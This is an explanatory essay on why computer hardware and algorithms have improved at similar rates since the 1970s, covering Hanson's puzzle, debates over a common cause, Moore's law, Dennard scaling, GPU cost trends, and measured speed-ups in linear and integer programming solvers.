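# Why computer hardware and algorithms have both improved so fast since the 1970s, and whether one cause can explain it

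## The puzzle of two similar rates

A computer solves a problem by carrying out elementary operations such as additions and comparisons. The time it takes depends on how many operations the method requires and how many the machine performs each second, and both have improved greatly since the 1970s. By 2013 a calculation cost about a millionth of what it had four decades earlier. Over the same period, mathematicians and programmers found methods for many problems that reach the same answer with far fewer operations, often reducing the number by a similar factor. Designing chips and designing methods are different kinds of work, so it is not obvious why they advanced at similar rates. The question matters in practice because forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually assume that both kinds of progress will continue.

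Hardware progress is growth in the number of calculations a machine can perform per second or per dollar, whatever program it runs. If a new machine makes 100 times as many comparisons per second as an old one, a program that only makes comparisons finishes 100 times sooner. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and algorithmic progress is a fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed result on unchanged hardware. To find a name in an alphabetical directory of a million names, a program that reads from the top makes about 500,000 comparisons on average. A program that checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats the step on what remains needs at most 20 comparisons, a 25,000-fold reduction on the same machine.

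Someone who adopts the new machine and the new program together gets the product of the two gains. Write W for the number of operations a method requires and S for the number a machine performs per second. The running time is W/S, and so

speed-up = (W_old / W_new) × (S_new / S_old)

which here comes to 25,000 × 100, or 2.5 million. Because the factors multiply, the sensible way to divide the credit between them is by logarithms. A 100-fold gain is two factors of ten and a 25,000-fold gain is about 4.4 of them, which gives the better program roughly 69 percent of the total.

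But the 25,000-fold saving applies only to the million-name list. On a list of 1,000 names, the slow program makes about 500 comparisons and the fast one at most 10, so the saving is only 50-fold. An algorithm is scale-dependent if its advantage over older ones grows with the size of the problem or with the compute used (the number of operations performed). This makes the two factors harder to separate, because people with faster machines tend to take on larger problems.

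### Factors, annual rates and doubling times

Sources give progress as a total factor, an annual rate or a doubling time, so comparing them requires conversion. If something improves by a factor F over T years, its continuous growth rate is g = (ln F) / T, where ln is the natural logarithm. The yearly multiplier is e^g, or the T-th root of F. The doubling time is (ln 2) / g, or about 0.693 / g.

A millionfold fall in cost over 40 years gives g = ln(1,000,000) / 40 = 13.8 / 40 = 0.345. The amount a dollar buys is therefore multiplied by 1.41 each year, a 41 percent increase, and doubles in 0.693 / 0.345 years, or almost exactly two years. As a check, 40 years contain twenty two-year doublings, and 2^20 is 1,048,576. This pace matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.

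*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that the number of calculations a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, while the efficiency of AI algorithms improves about threefold a year. The same conversion gives doubling times of 2.6 years for calculations per dollar and less than eight months for algorithmic efficiency. Threefold a year is ninefold in two years, so a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,100 in 2024.

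### Hanson's question

In a 2013 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson asked what other widely useful thing had improved anywhere near as fast as computer hardware, whose cost had fallen a millionfold. Algorithms seemed to have done so. He judged their growth rates to be "well within a factor of two" of the hardware rates, and thought the coincidence called for an explanation.

His evidence was a few quotations from a draft by Katja Grace, whose finished report put algorithmic gains at roughly 50 to 100 percent of hardware gains (Grace (2013), *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*). Three of the quotations give separate improvement factors for hardware and algorithms. The ratio of the algorithmic growth rate to the hardware growth rate is the logarithm of the algorithm factor divided by the logarithm of the hardware factor, since the number of years cancels.

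| Problem | Period | Hardware factor | Algorithm factor | Algorithm rate ÷ hardware rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A production-planning benchmark | 15 years | 1,000 | 43,000 | 1.5 |
| Sparse linear systems (large sets of equations with mostly zero coefficients) | 25 years | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.5 |
| The N-body problem (the motion of many bodies that attract one another) | 30 years | 10 million | 10 billion | 1.4 |

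All three ratios fall within Hanson's factor of two, with algorithms ahead, but they are weak evidence for a general claim. The production-planning figure comes from a White House advisory report, and *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses a 2010 statement by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology as its example of the "bold claims" people make about algorithms.

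"Within a factor of two" is also a looser match than it sounds, because it refers to rates and not to totals. If hardware improves a millionfold in 40 years, an algorithm that improves at half that rate gains a factor of 1,000, and one that improves at twice the rate gains a factor of a trillion. Both would count as matching. The coincidence is still interesting because most rates would fall far outside even this wide band. Something that improves by 3 percent a year, for example, gets about 3.3 times better in 40 years, and its continuous growth rate is less than a tenth of the hardware rate. So there are two facts to explain, that both rates are very high and that they are near each other, and an explanation of one need not explain the other.

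Hanson was surprised mostly because people organise the two kinds of work so differently. Huge companies make hardware, and they depend on economies of scale, close coordination and internal research. Algorithms, as he described it, come from many small artisans who watch and copy one another and mostly keep to their own special problem. One reader objected that these artisans are largely graduate students, whom universities steadily supply, fund and press to publish improvements on each other's work. If so, algorithm research is more organised than Hanson suggested, and its steady progress is less surprising. That still would not explain why its rate of progress is close to the chip industry's.

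Hanson listed four candidate causes:

- Digital: hardware and algorithms are both digital technologies, and formal reasoning is unusually helpful in developing those.
- Software: specialists in both fields work with software tools, so better tools speed up both.
- Algorithms: new algorithms are what makes each new generation of hardware possible.
- Hardware: decent ideas for better algorithms are always plentiful, but most are hard to explore until computers become fast enough.

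Under the digital and software candidates, a common driver sets the pace of both kinds of progress, while under the other two, one kind causes the other. Hanson gave the most attention to the hardware candidate and drew some testable predictions from it. He later added to the post that hardware could also lead in another way. People might already know of better algorithms whose initial overhead is too large for small machines, and adopt them only as machines grow.

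The directory shows how overhead can delay the use of a known method. Suppose a new list of the million names arrives each day in no particular order. The fast search needs a sorted list, and sorting takes about 20 million comparisons. An office whose machine can manage ten searches a day would need only 5 million comparisons to do them by reading from the top, so sorting would not be worthwhile. An office whose machine can manage 1,000 searches a day would need 500 million comparisons with the slow method, but about 20 million to sort the list and then use the fast one. The second office gets a 25-fold algorithmic gain from a method that the first office could already have known about.

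### The 2023 argument over a third factor

Ten years later, Matthew Barnett discussed the coincidence in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, which argues that the availability of compute is the most important determinant of AI progress. Algorithms have mattered about as much as compute in several fields, including chess and integer programming (optimization with whole-number decisions). This is a problem for Barnett's view if algorithmic progress is independent of compute, because compute would then explain only about half of the improvement in those fields.

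Barnett considered three possible sources of algorithmic progress. The first is theoretical insights that people can adopt quickly. The second is insights that depend on scale, because the algorithms do not work well on slower hardware. The third is experimentation, since testing all the reasonable candidates for a new algorithm may itself take a lot of compute. Theoretical insight gives no reason for the two rates to be similar. The other two sources depend on hardware, and Barnett, citing Hanson, thought that they easily explain the coincidence. He therefore favoured the explanation that cheaper computing causes algorithmic progress. He called this conclusion speculative and recommended holding it only tentatively, since even the rate of algorithmic progress was uncertain.

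A hardware-led explanation gives a good reason for algorithms to improve when hardware does, but it seems not to explain the similar rates so easily. For the rates to match, each doubling of hardware speed must bring roughly a halving of the computation needed. This can happen. Suppose machines become 1,000 times faster and people respond by searching alphabetical lists of a million names instead of 1,000. The advantage of binary search over checking names one by one then rises from about 50-fold to 25,000-fold. That is a 500-fold gain without any new discovery, and its growth rate is only about a tenth lower than the hardware's. But the result depends on this pair of methods, whose gap widens almost in proportion to the length of the list. If a new algorithm were three times better than the old one at every size, faster hardware would add nothing to its advantage. The ratio is even harder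 to predict when faster hardware helps by allowing more experiments, since a thousand times as many trials could turn up a great many improvements or hardly any.

Jess Riedel, a senior research scientist at NTT Research, objected in the comments on different grounds. Barnett had written that impressive AI results tended to come when computing became cheap enough, rather than when someone found the right theory of intelligence. Riedel compared this to saying that flight depended more on engine power than on theory. Aeroplanes did appear soon after engines became powerful enough for their weight, but the Wright brothers beat rivals who had put more emphasis on engines, so flight required both power and theory. Riedel suggested that Barnett's claim would be better framed as one about intervention, in which algorithms would follow if an outside shock changed the quantity of compute and nothing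 else.

Riedel doubted that version too, because both of the explanations Barnett favoured have compute driving progress in algorithms, and neither allows for a third factor that drives the two together. Riedel suggested that this factor could be how long researchers take to communicate, how fast the economy grows, how fast individuals learn, or how fast they adopt new technology. On this view, compute and algorithms may each be improving about as fast as they can, given that humans do the work. The historical correlation would be the same as under Barnett's account, but extra compute from the outside shock would leave the pace of algorithm research roughly unchanged.

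Barnett granted that flight needs both engines and theory, and called a common cause "somewhat plausible", but he saw no particular reason to believe in one. If such a factor set the pace of hardware and algorithms, why had other technologies that share it not grown at similar rates? Hardware had improved incredibly fast over 70 years, and a general limit on innovation would be an odd explanation for two rates that so plainly exceed the general run. (The two also disagreed about what past automation implies for AI.)

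This is a good objection to the broad factors on Riedel's list, since economic growth and human learning affect work on batteries and bridges as much as work on chips. It is weaker if fields share a pace but take steps of different sizes. Suppose research proceeds in rounds, and communication and learning fix the length of a round at two years in every field. If hardware and algorithms double in each round while some other technology gains 6 percent, the computing fields improve by 41 percent a year and the other by 3 percent, even though all three keep the same pace. Riedel's third factor is still viable in this form, but the speed of communication alone does not explain why a round of chip research and a round of algorithm research yield such similar gains. Hanson's digital candidate might explain that.

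### Why forecasts depend on the cause

Forecasters commonly treat hardware and algorithms as separate terms and multiply them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better hardware, growing investment in hardware and more efficient algorithms into "effective compute", which it estimates grows about tenfold a year. Investment contributes a factor of about 2.5. Multiplying that by the factors of 1.3 for hardware and 3 for algorithms in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives 9.75, close to the tenfold estimate. The algorithm factor is the least certain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year.

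The cause of the match makes no difference to the product as long as every term keeps growing at its old rate, but it matters once one of those rates changes. For example, the compute available to AI developers might stop growing, perhaps because they could get no more chips or money. If algorithms improve independently at threefold a year, effective compute would still grow 243-fold in five years. If algorithmic progress depends strictly on hardware, it would fade too, perhaps after a delay while researchers used up what the existing machines allow, and total growth would approach zero. If a common driver is behind both, the outcome depends on why compute stopped growing. A shortage of chips would not affect the driver, so algorithms would keep improving, but a shortage of researchers would slow both hardware and algorithms.

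Recent work on AI does not settle which of these to expect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured algorithmic progress in language models. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett (not the Barnett of the 2023 exchange) estimated the computation used to develop a catalogue of innovations, and found that half of them could have been developed under a limit of eight H100 chips. These findings can be reconciled, because researchers can discover an algorithm on a small machine even if its benefits appear mainly on a large one, and a count of innovations does not measure how much each was worth.

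Riedel thought the causal structure would matter most once AI contributes substantially to its own improvement. AI could do this by writing better algorithms, by improving chip manufacturing, or by making products whose revenue pays for more compute and more researchers. Writing algorithms needs no new factories. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a loop in which automated AI research improves algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware, so that systems might go from human-level to superintelligent within months or a few years. If better algorithms depend on ever more compute for experiments, or show their advantage only on ever larger machines, a fixed stock of chips would slow or stop that loop. If the limit is instead how fast humans communicate and learn, the loop could continue, because automated researchers might not share that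 limit.

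## Computing hardware: the falling cost of a calculation

Hardware progress can be measured in components per chip, the speed of one processor, operations per dollar, or operations per joule. All four rose quickly for about thirty years, largely because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller. Since about 2005 they have grown at different rates, so whether hardware and algorithms seem to have improved equally fast can now depend on the measure chosen.

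### Smaller transistors, lower costs

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wires between them. Manufacturers print the patterns for many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The cost depends more on the wafer's area than on the number of transistors. If each transistor takes up half the area, the wafer holds twice as many and each costs about half as much. Making each transistor 30 percent shorter and narrower is enough to halve its area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half.

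In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components on chips made since 1959 and saw a nearly straight line on logarithmic paper. He extended it from 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975, a doubling every year. Moore focused on the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Packaging adds more to the cost per component when a chip has few of them, but a chip with too many is likely to contain a defect that ruins it. As manufacturing improved, the lowest-cost number of components rose. The forecast for 1975 came true, and that year Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years. His colleague David House later put the doubling time for speed at 18 months, because transistors were getting faster as well as more numerous.

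### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his team at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor so that it also switches faster and uses less power. Their rule was to divide every dimension by the same factor k and to divide the voltage by k too. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same and the transistor works as before. The other effects follow:

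- Capacitance (the charge a transistor must store for each volt) is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of its insulating layer. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
- The current also falls by k. Switching time is proportional to capacitance × voltage / current, so it falls by k, and the clock that paces the chip can run k times as fast.
- Power is voltage × current, so each transistor uses k² times less. Since k² times as many now fit in the same area, the heat from each square millimetre does not change.

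| Quantity | Change | When transistor area halves (k = 1.41) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × k² | 2 times |
| Clock speed | × k | 1.41 times |
| Power per transistor | ÷ k² | 0.5 times |
| Power per unit area | none | 1 |
| Energy per switching event | ÷ k³ | 0.35 times |
| Switching events per second per unit area | × k³ | 2.8 times |

Each halving of transistor area allowed 2.8 times as much switching with no extra heat. Clock speeds rose 37 percent a year, from about 5 million cycles per second in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000.

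The scheme failed because voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and the leak grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. The energy of a switching event is proportional to capacitance × voltage², so if designers shrink every dimension by a factor of k but leave the voltage alone, that energy falls only by a factor of k instead of k³. With k² times as many transistors switching k times as often, the heat per unit area rises by a factor of k², so each halving of transistor area doubles it. Even at the old clock speed, each halving raises the heat per unit area by a factor of k, or 41 percent. By about 2005 chips had reached the limit of affordable cooling, and clock speeds levelled off at around 3.5 billion cycles per second.

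### What replaced faster clocks

Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used them to build several processors, or cores, side by side. How much this helps depends on the program. If a fraction p of the work has to run in sequence and n cores share the rest, then

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program's work must be done sequentially, 16 cores make it 6.4 times faster than one core does, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. This limit matters less for work on large collections of data, because each core can process its own share and people can use extra cores to solve bigger problems. But before 2005 a new processor sped up almost any program, whereas an additional core helps only if someone has written the program to divide its work. Some of the apparent hardware progress since then therefore depends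 on programmers.

Graphics processing units (GPUs) take the same idea much further. Engineers designed them to draw images, which means applying one instruction to many pieces of data at once, and the same design suits the matrix multiplications that dominate AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes across 102 of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's H100 boards have at least 14,592 cores for 32-bit arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia also added tensor cores, specialised units that multiply small matrices. Each of the original tensor cores could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

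Chips also calculate faster at lower precision. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit number, and halving the bits usually doubles the number of operations a chip can do each second. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, developers had used up most of the easy gains by 2025.

Specialisation has drawbacks for other users. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's top chips have become slower at it since 2022, as the company used the chip space for AI.

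Lower precision also inflates some popular figures for hardware progress. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, refers to a roughly thousandfold gain in AI performance in eight years. It compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a 2016 chip with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on the B200 of 2024, and the B200 figure also assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the B200's ordinary 16-bit speed as 2,250 trillion operations per second. The gain at constant precision was therefore about 118-fold, and the remaining factor of nine came from lower precision and skipped zeros.

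It is unclear whether the factor of nine should count as a hardware improvement. A 4-bit multiplication is a different calculation from a 16-bit one, and it is useful only because researchers found ways to run AI models with less precise numbers. Those methods are closer to algorithmic progress, although the gain also required chips designed for 4-bit arithmetic.

### What a dollar has bought since the 1940s

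The economist William Nordhaus (2007) tried to measure what computers do rather than what they contain. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, he collected prices and performance for 253 devices and compared each with a person calculating by hand, who takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. Because no single test suits every era, he linked several: addition times for the oldest machines, formulas that include memory and word length for mid-century ones, and suites of real programs for modern computers. Errors in such a chain could grow large over a trillionfold gain in performance, so a colleague checked the index by timing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this test and 410 billion times as fast by the index.

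Progress was slow before the Second World War and extremely fast after it, with a break around 1944. Nordhaus reports logarithmic growth rates, so his average of 45 percent a year since 1945 means a yearly gain of 57 percent. The table converts his inflation-adjusted rates for each period and adds later ones from *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which extended his approach to 2022.

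| Period | Gain in computation per dollar, per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years | Nordhaus |
| 2000–2005 | 57% | 1.5 years | Coyle and Hampton |
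| 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |

The two series are not fully comparable, because Nordhaus priced mostly whole computers while Coyle and Hampton priced central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most programs. Nordhaus's rates also depend on the test used. Performance per dollar rose 68 percent a year between 1992 and 2002 on a benchmark for personal computers, but 86 percent a year on his index.

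Even so, hardware did not advance at a steady pace. In logarithmic terms, the amount of computation a dollar could buy grew more than three times as fast in 1985–1995 as in the decade before, and Nordhaus could not explain an earlier slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s. Performance also did not simply follow the number of components. Between 1982 and 2001, it grew 18 percentage points a year faster than it would have by doubling every 18 months. Nordhaus attributes that doubling time to Moore, but it was House's figure for speed. Moore's figure for components was two years, which makes the gap about 29 points.

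The comparison with algorithms depends on which hardware estimate is used. Hanson's millionfold fall in cost is a continuous rate of 0.345 a year, but Nordhaus's price of computation fell at a rate of 0.507 a year between 1969 and 2005. An algorithm that kept pace with Hanson's figure would have improved at two-thirds of the hardware rate by Nordhaus's measure.

Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s. Until then, the number of tasks a processor could finish in a given time kept growing at its old pace, but their figures show costs already falling much more slowly after 2005, when Dennard scaling ended. They report a 1.4 percent annual decline in cost after 2015, but they express their rates in base-10 logarithms, and the actual fall is about 3 percent a year. This figure averages four tests with very different results. The cost of processing many whole-number tasks together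 fell by 11 percent a year, while the cost of finishing a single task with decimal arithmetic rose by 15 percent. Without the latter test, the average fall would be about 9 percent. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and shortages during the pandemic may have raised prices, so the slowdown may not be entirely technical.

Users were also moving work to other chips. The cost of 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs fell by 17 percent a year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton estimated that the cost for GPUs and CPUs combined fell by 4 to 17 percent a year, depending on whether they assumed that GPUs did a twentieth or half of all computing by 2022. The slowdown is therefore severe for programs that need a CPU but fairly mild for those that can use a GPU. The logarithm of performance per dollar rose almost six times as fast for GPUs as for CPUs in those years, so the rates of improvement for two kinds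 of hardware can differ by much more than Hanson's factor of two.

### Current rates for AI chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential trends to the peak speeds of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, using release prices not adjusted for inflation. Zheng and colleagues fitted trends for similar chips but reported the cost and energy of a fixed amount of computation. If that cost falls 30 percent in a year, a dollar buys 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much computation as it did the year before. Epoch AI gives a long-run doubling time for computation per dollar, and its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a yearly rate of improvement in energy efficiency. For chips sold since 2023, Epoch AI weights each chip model by what buyers spent on it and multiplies operations by their number of bits, so that a switch to numbers with fewer bits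 does not count as progress.

| Measure | Period | Gain per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 62% | 1.4 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Speed of one chip, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 51% | 1.7 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Operations per dollar, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Operations per dollar, 16-bit | to 2024 | 43% | 1.9 years | Zheng and colleagues |
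| Operations per dollar, across generations | since early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years | Epoch AI |
| Operations per dollar, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Operations per joule, 16-bit, top chips | 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Operations per joule, 16-bit | 2016–2024 | 45% | 1.9 years | Zheng and colleagues |
| Operations per joule, leading chips | to 2024 | 40% | 2.1 years | Epoch AI |

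The speed of a single chip rises faster than speed per dollar or speed per joule, partly because chips are getting bigger, using more power and becoming more expensive. Release prices in the Nvidia sample rose by 15 percent a year and power consumption by about 5 percent, so speed per joule improves more than speed per dollar. Between 1946 and 2009, the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years. AI chips have roughly matched that pace or fallen a little short of it.

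Some of these rates are less reliable than they look. Before 2016 Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the older models. 16-bit units and tensor cores then raised performance roughly tenfold. Without that jump, speed would have grown by about 43 percent a year over the 18 years instead of 62. Zheng and colleagues' prices of $92 per trillion operations per second for the V100 of 2017 and $16 for the B200 imply that performance per dollar rose by only 28 percent a year, well below their fitted trend. The spending-weighted figure covers just three years, with almost no progress until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. All of the rates also use peak speeds. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the chip, has grown by only 23 percent a year, so many programs leave much of the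 new arithmetic capacity idle.

Operations per dollar is probably the best measure here, since a buyer with a fixed budget can choose between more chips and better programs. For AI hardware, this figure still doubles roughly every two years, much as components per chip did under Moore's law. But AI algorithms improve threefold each year by the estimate quoted earlier, which is about three times as fast in logarithmic terms. The two rates are within a factor of two of each other only if algorithms improve at the low end of the estimates, or if the hardware figure, like Huang's, includes the gains from lower precision.

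### The research effort behind Moore's law

Doublings can come at a steady rate even if some take more work than others. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. For chips, the growth rate is that of Moore's law, about 35 percent a year in logarithmic terms. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. This gives an effective number rather than a headcount, because it counts spending on laboratories and equipment as the number of salaries it would have paid for.

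By this measure, doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Because the rate of doubling stayed about the same, research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

The spending data are imperfect because companies do not report spending on density separately from spending on other improvements. A deeper objection is to measuring output as percentage growth. A doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip, whereas a recent one adds billions, so researchers have become far more productive if one counts transistors. But percentage growth is the relevant measure for the comparison with algorithms, because it sets the doubling time. Any proposed common cause has to fit the fact that hardware kept its pace only because research effort grew enormously. If algorithmic ideas have also become harder to find, either the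 effort devoted to them must have grown too or cheaper computing must have made up the difference.

### Roadmaps and self-fulfilment

To some extent, companies chose the rate of improvement and then spent whatever they needed to maintain it, which would explain why the rate stayed constant while the effort grew. From the early 1990s, the US Semiconductor Industry Association published a roadmap for chip manufacturing, which became an international project later in the decade and continued until 2016. It listed the feature sizes and other properties that chips would need to stay on trend, up to 15 years ahead, and marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.

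Moore's forecast helped bring about the progress it described by giving the industry a shared timetable. The industry needed one because no company makes a new generation of chips alone. Separate firms supply the machines that print the patterns, the light-sensitive materials, the test equipment and the design software. A supplier would have had nobody to sell to if it finished two years early, and could have held up all the others if it finished two years late. With a shared timetable, each firm could invest expecting the rest to be ready. Chip companies also expected their competitors to meet the timetable, so falling behind was dangerous.

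But a target works only if the technology allows it. Car makers would fail even if they all agreed to build a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of fuel. Chip makers could meet their targets because chips consist of enormous numbers of nearly identical parts that had plenty of room to shrink, and twice as many parts can do about twice as much work. Even so, manufacturers could not keep raising clock speeds after 2005, despite strong reasons to do so, because they had reached physical limits.

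The timing also counts against Moore's law being purely self-fulfilling. Nordhaus found that the cost of computation was already falling rapidly in the twenty years before Moore's forecast, when machines used vacuum tubes and then separate transistors. The decade in which he found the fastest decline, 1985–1995, was mostly over before the industry had a roadmap. So coordination may explain why the doublings came so regularly, and perhaps why companies settled on two years instead of three, but it does not explain why rapid progress was possible.

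It also doesn't directly explain why algorithms improved at a similar rate, because algorithm researchers had no comparable timetable. They could have used the hardware one, by developing methods for the machines they expected to have in five years. In that case, the pace of algorithmic progress would have been influenced by expected hardware as well as the machines already on sale.

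## Optimization software: linear and integer programming

To separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms, researchers have to run old programs on new machines, or the same program on machines of different ages. Optimization software suits these tests because companies have sold it in numbered versions since the 1980s, and some of the old versions still run.

### Linear and mixed-integer programs

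A linear program is the problem of choosing quantities to minimise or maximise a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. The mathematician Martin Grötschel uses a diet of potatoes and beans as an example in his lecture slides (Grötschel (2014), *Solving Linear and Integer Programs*). In a version with slightly different numbers, a portion of either food costs a dollar. Potatoes supply 2 units of one nutrient and 1 of another, beans supply 1 and 2, and the diet needs 4 units of each nutrient. With x portions of potatoes and y of beans, the problem is

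minimise x + y, subject to 2x + y ≥ 4, x + 2y ≥ 4, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

The cheapest diet has 4/3 portions of each food and costs $2.67. If the shop sells only whole portions, the problem becomes an integer program. If only some of the quantities have to be whole numbers, it is a mixed-integer program. Rounding 4/3 down to one portion of each food leaves the diet short of both nutrients, and rounding up to two costs $4. The cheapest diet in whole portions is one portion of one food and two of the other, for $3. Airlines use linear and integer programs to assign aircraft and crews, sometimes with millions of variables.

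On a graph, the constraints mark out a region of acceptable diets, and the cheapest diet is at one of its corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from one corner to a better neighbouring one until no neighbour is better. It might start at four portions of potatoes, move to 4/3 portions each of potatoes and beans, and stop there because the next corner, four portions of beans, costs more. Interior-point methods, which became practical after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, approach the best corner through the middle of the region. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. By the mid-1990s developers had found, to their surprise, that applying the simplex method to the dual was usually faster than applying it to the original. Optimization software also saves time with presolve, which simplifies a problem before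 the main method starts, for example by removing constraints that others imply.

For whole-number problems, programs use branch and bound. They first ignore the whole-number requirement and solve the linear program. If a quantity comes out fractional, they split the problem in two. Since x is 4/3 here, one branch requires x ≤ 1 and the other x ≥ 2. The best diet in each branch happens to have whole quantities and costs $3, so the search ends. A larger problem may need millions of branches, although a program can discard any branch whose linear solution is no better than a whole-number solution it already has.

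Cutting planes reduce the branching by adding constraints that rule out fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. Adding the two nutrient constraints gives 3x + 3y ≥ 8, so x + y is at least 2.67, and for whole portions at least 3. With x + y ≥ 3 in the problem, every corner of the region is a whole-number diet, and the simplex method finds the answer without branching.

### The 43-million-fold claim

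A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Of this 43-million-fold improvement, a factor of about 1,000 came from faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 from better algorithms. Hanson's production-planning figure comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 White House advisory report, which credits the claim to Grötschel. In a March 2011 New York Times article on the subject, the computer scientist Edward Lazowska said that algorithms made the gains of Moore's law "look trivial". The Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) repeats the quotation.

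The measurements came from Robert Bixby, a founder of the companies behind two leading solvers (programs for such problems), CPLEX and Gurobi. The model had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, gives the times for three versions of CPLEX on the same 2-gigahertz Pentium 4 computer:

| Version | Year of release | Time | Speed-up |
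|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 | 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
| CPLEX 5.0 | 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 9.0 | 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The 82 years appear to be an extrapolation, since 29.8 days times 1,000 is almost exactly that long, but the algorithmic factor was measured. In a 2015 version of the same talk, Bixby points out that the method was still Dantzig's original simplex. Developers had found much better ways of carrying it out, such as arithmetic that takes advantage of the zeros in large models.

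The production-planning model was also far from typical, with an algorithmic gain 13 times the average for a whole set of linear programs. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that average as 3,300-fold between 1988 and 2004, alongside a 1,600-fold gain from hardware. Even the average favors the newer software, because it compares the original simplex method with the fastest of three methods, chosen separately for each problem.

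Reported gains vary so much because a method that is slow on one problem may be fast on another, so the result depends on which problem is tested. *Linear Programming* (Bixby, 2022) describes an airline's fleet-assignment model from the late 1980s that took 27,765 seconds to solve with the original simplex method. An improved dual simplex method solved it in 273 seconds on the same workstation, about 100 times faster. But on a crew-scheduling problem with 1.3 million variables, the dual method was slower, taking 416 seconds compared with 93 for the original.

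Computer makers had a commercial interest in better optimization algorithms. An airline was willing to buy computers if someone could solve its fleet-assignment model, and a Cray employee worked on the problem with CPLEX's developers. Silicon Graphics, which also wanted to sell computers, later helped develop an interior-point solver about 40 times as fast as IBM's. By Bixby's account, newer hardware made it three to four times as fast, running on eight processors another four to five times, and a better algorithm for ordering the equations another three to four times. Customers wanted their problems solved, and the same projects improved both computers and algorithms.

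### Bixby's tests of successive versions

In 2007 Bixby ran a much larger test on mixed-integer programs. He collected about 1,850 real problems and tried twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on identical machines, stopping any run after 30,000 seconds. He compared each version with the one before it on the problems that at least one of the two could solve, and took the geometric mean of the speed-ups. Multiplying these averages gave a total speed-up of 29,530 times.

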